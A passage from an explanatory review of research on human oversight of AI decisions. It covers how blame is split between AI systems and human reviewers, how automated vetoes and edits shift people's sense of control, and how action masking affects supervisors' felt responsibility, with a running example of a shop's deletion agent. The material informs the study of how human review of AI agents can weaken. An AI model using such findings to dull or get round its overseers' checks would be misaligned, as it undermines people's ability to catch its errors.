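|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | The same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | The other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

With the dose held constant, all three groups rated the doctor's decision as more reasonable when it matched the AI's advice. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. The doctor in these stories either accepted the advice or replaced it, so the study doesn't test edits. But if reviewers expect to be judged in a similar way, they have a reason to leave a draft alone even when they doubt it. Awad and colleagues likewise warn that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistake, so that the blame falls on the machine.

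In their first study, the incentive to do nothing was modest. A human second driver received 87 points of blame for a wrong intervention and 73 for a missed one. By those figures, a reviewer who cared only about blame would make an edit that was 80% as likely to cause harm as the original command (0.8 × 87 = 70, which is less than 73), but not one that was 90% as likely (0.9 × 87 = 78).

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) provides some evidence about real edited text from newsrooms. An editor traced the mistakes in short news videos made with an AI writing tool and attributed 11 of 15 major errors and 15 of 19 minor ones to the AI, although the people making the videos had accepted the errors and filmed them. When a person had edited an AI-drafted script, the editor counted any incorrect information in it as the AI's, so these figures partly reflect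 the counting rule.

People may be held responsible for errors an AI made. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), six journalists, mostly discussing hypothetical cases, held a human author or editor responsible for AI errors. One of them placed responsibility with management unless the employee had been negligent, reasoning that no organisation can employ enough people to check everything. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) similarly uses an invented case to separate who wrote a piece of code from who is responsible for it. A developer approves a faulty line written by a model, which leaves open whether the developer is responsible for the failure.

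A court can't assign fault to an AI, so a jury that blames the AI has to reassign the AI's share to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 people in the US acted as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, one of which involved lost data. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI, and 36% of them gave the AI a share. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

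Some of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift. Even a small shift can matter, because under an American rule called contributory negligence, a victim who is at all at fault gets no compensation. The shop's owner is both the victim and the person who asked for the deletion, so some of the agent's share of the blame could easily move to them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover full compensation from anyone who deployed or used the AI without reasonable care.

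### How much help people accept before they feel less in control

When a machine corrects a person, the person can feel more in control or less. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency.

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half of the trials, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square, and the students didn't know about this help. Each ignored press was a veto, since the dot kept going as before until the next press.

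When the dot took 0.4 or 0.7 seconds to respond to a key, the students felt more in control when the computer helped, even though it was ignoring some of their commands. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the help made no difference to how they felt or how fast they finished. The task was easier at that delay, and the students made fewer mistakes for the computer to ignore.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, tested edits instead. People used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar, and the computer removed a fixed fraction of their error. With 90% removed, someone who was 5 centimetres off saw the cursor half a centimetre off. This is blending, where the person's share α is 1 minus the fraction removed.

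Two groups of 30 people moved a cursor with a joystick and rated their control from 1 to 7. They felt more in control when the computer removed 33% of their error than when it removed none. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those without help, even though at 90% the joystick determined only a tenth of the cursor's distance from the target. At 95% and 100%, they felt less in control, although they thought they were performing better. They didn't know about the help, but Ueda and colleagues cite another experiment in which help increased people's sense of control even when they had been told about it.

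Other experiments found a weaker sense of control at lower levels of help. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews several that measured this indirectly, through people's estimates of the time between an action and its result. People tend to underestimate this time when the action is their own, so longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of control. The table compares these experiments with the two above.

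| Task | What the computer did | Type of correction | Effect on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a dot | Ignored wrong key presses | Veto | Rose when the dot responded slowly |
| Tracking a bar | Removed part of the error | Edit | Rose at 33%, fell at 95% and above |
| Pointing with a mouse | Helped the pointer reach its target | Edit | Held up with mild help, fell with medium and strong help |
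| Avoiding another plane in a flight simulator | Took over more and more of the steps | Takeover | Fell as automation increased |

In another experiment, people aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them varying amounts of control. Less control weakened their sense of agency when they missed the target, but not when they hit it. This supports an explanation also given by Wen and colleagues, that when people can't easily connect each movement with its effect, they judge their control partly by how well they are doing.

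These experiments don't show whether vetoes or edits are better for a person's sense of control, because none compared the two on the same task. The 90% figure is also specific to one task, and Ueda and colleagues expect the limit to be higher for equipment that responds slowly, such as a tanker.

In all of these tasks the computer had the correct goal, unlike a wheelchair that predicts the wrong door. The nearest comparison to that kind of mistake is another part of the joystick study, in which the computer made people's errors larger instead of smaller. When it increased them by 66%, people felt less in control than they did without any interference.

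People who use AI writing tools can see the help they get. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people wrote messages of gratitude with an AI, and those who accepted more of its suggestions felt less ownership and control. This is only a correlation, and people who cared less about their message may have accepted more suggestions. In *PeerPen* (2026), which studied replies to people seeking mental health support, several participants who edited the AI's text felt more like proofreaders than authors. They felt more secure in their ownership when they wrote the first draft and the AI improved it. The shop's reviewer also edits the AI's work, so they may feel less ownership than someone whose own work the AI improves.

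### Feeling in control and feeling responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency offered six actions, and an AI could grey out some as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. This is action masking applied to a person instead of an agent. In the last emergency, every option led to a crash.

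People with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. Decisions improved only when a single option was left. Removing some of the bad options therefore adds little safety, at least in this task, and leaving only one option makes the overseer feel less responsible.

People's sense of control seems to decline more gradually. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest with the most options, weaker with a medium number and weakest with one. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people can lose some of their sense of control and still feel fully responsible.

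People's sense of responsibility also depends on the outcome. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for wrong ones. The imagined bank employees, by contrast, took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI, but their mistake was hypothetical, while the students had real answers to defend.

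These feelings don't determine who is responsible. The students steering the dot felt more in control when the computer was ignoring some of their commands, and people blamed the distracted drivers for crashes they could hardly have prevented. Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control are common with automated systems, and that creating them on purpose raises ethical questions even if it keeps operators engaged. The shop can test whether its reviewer controls what the agent deletes by putting some wrong commands in the queue, using a copy of the database, and counting how many the reviewer catches.
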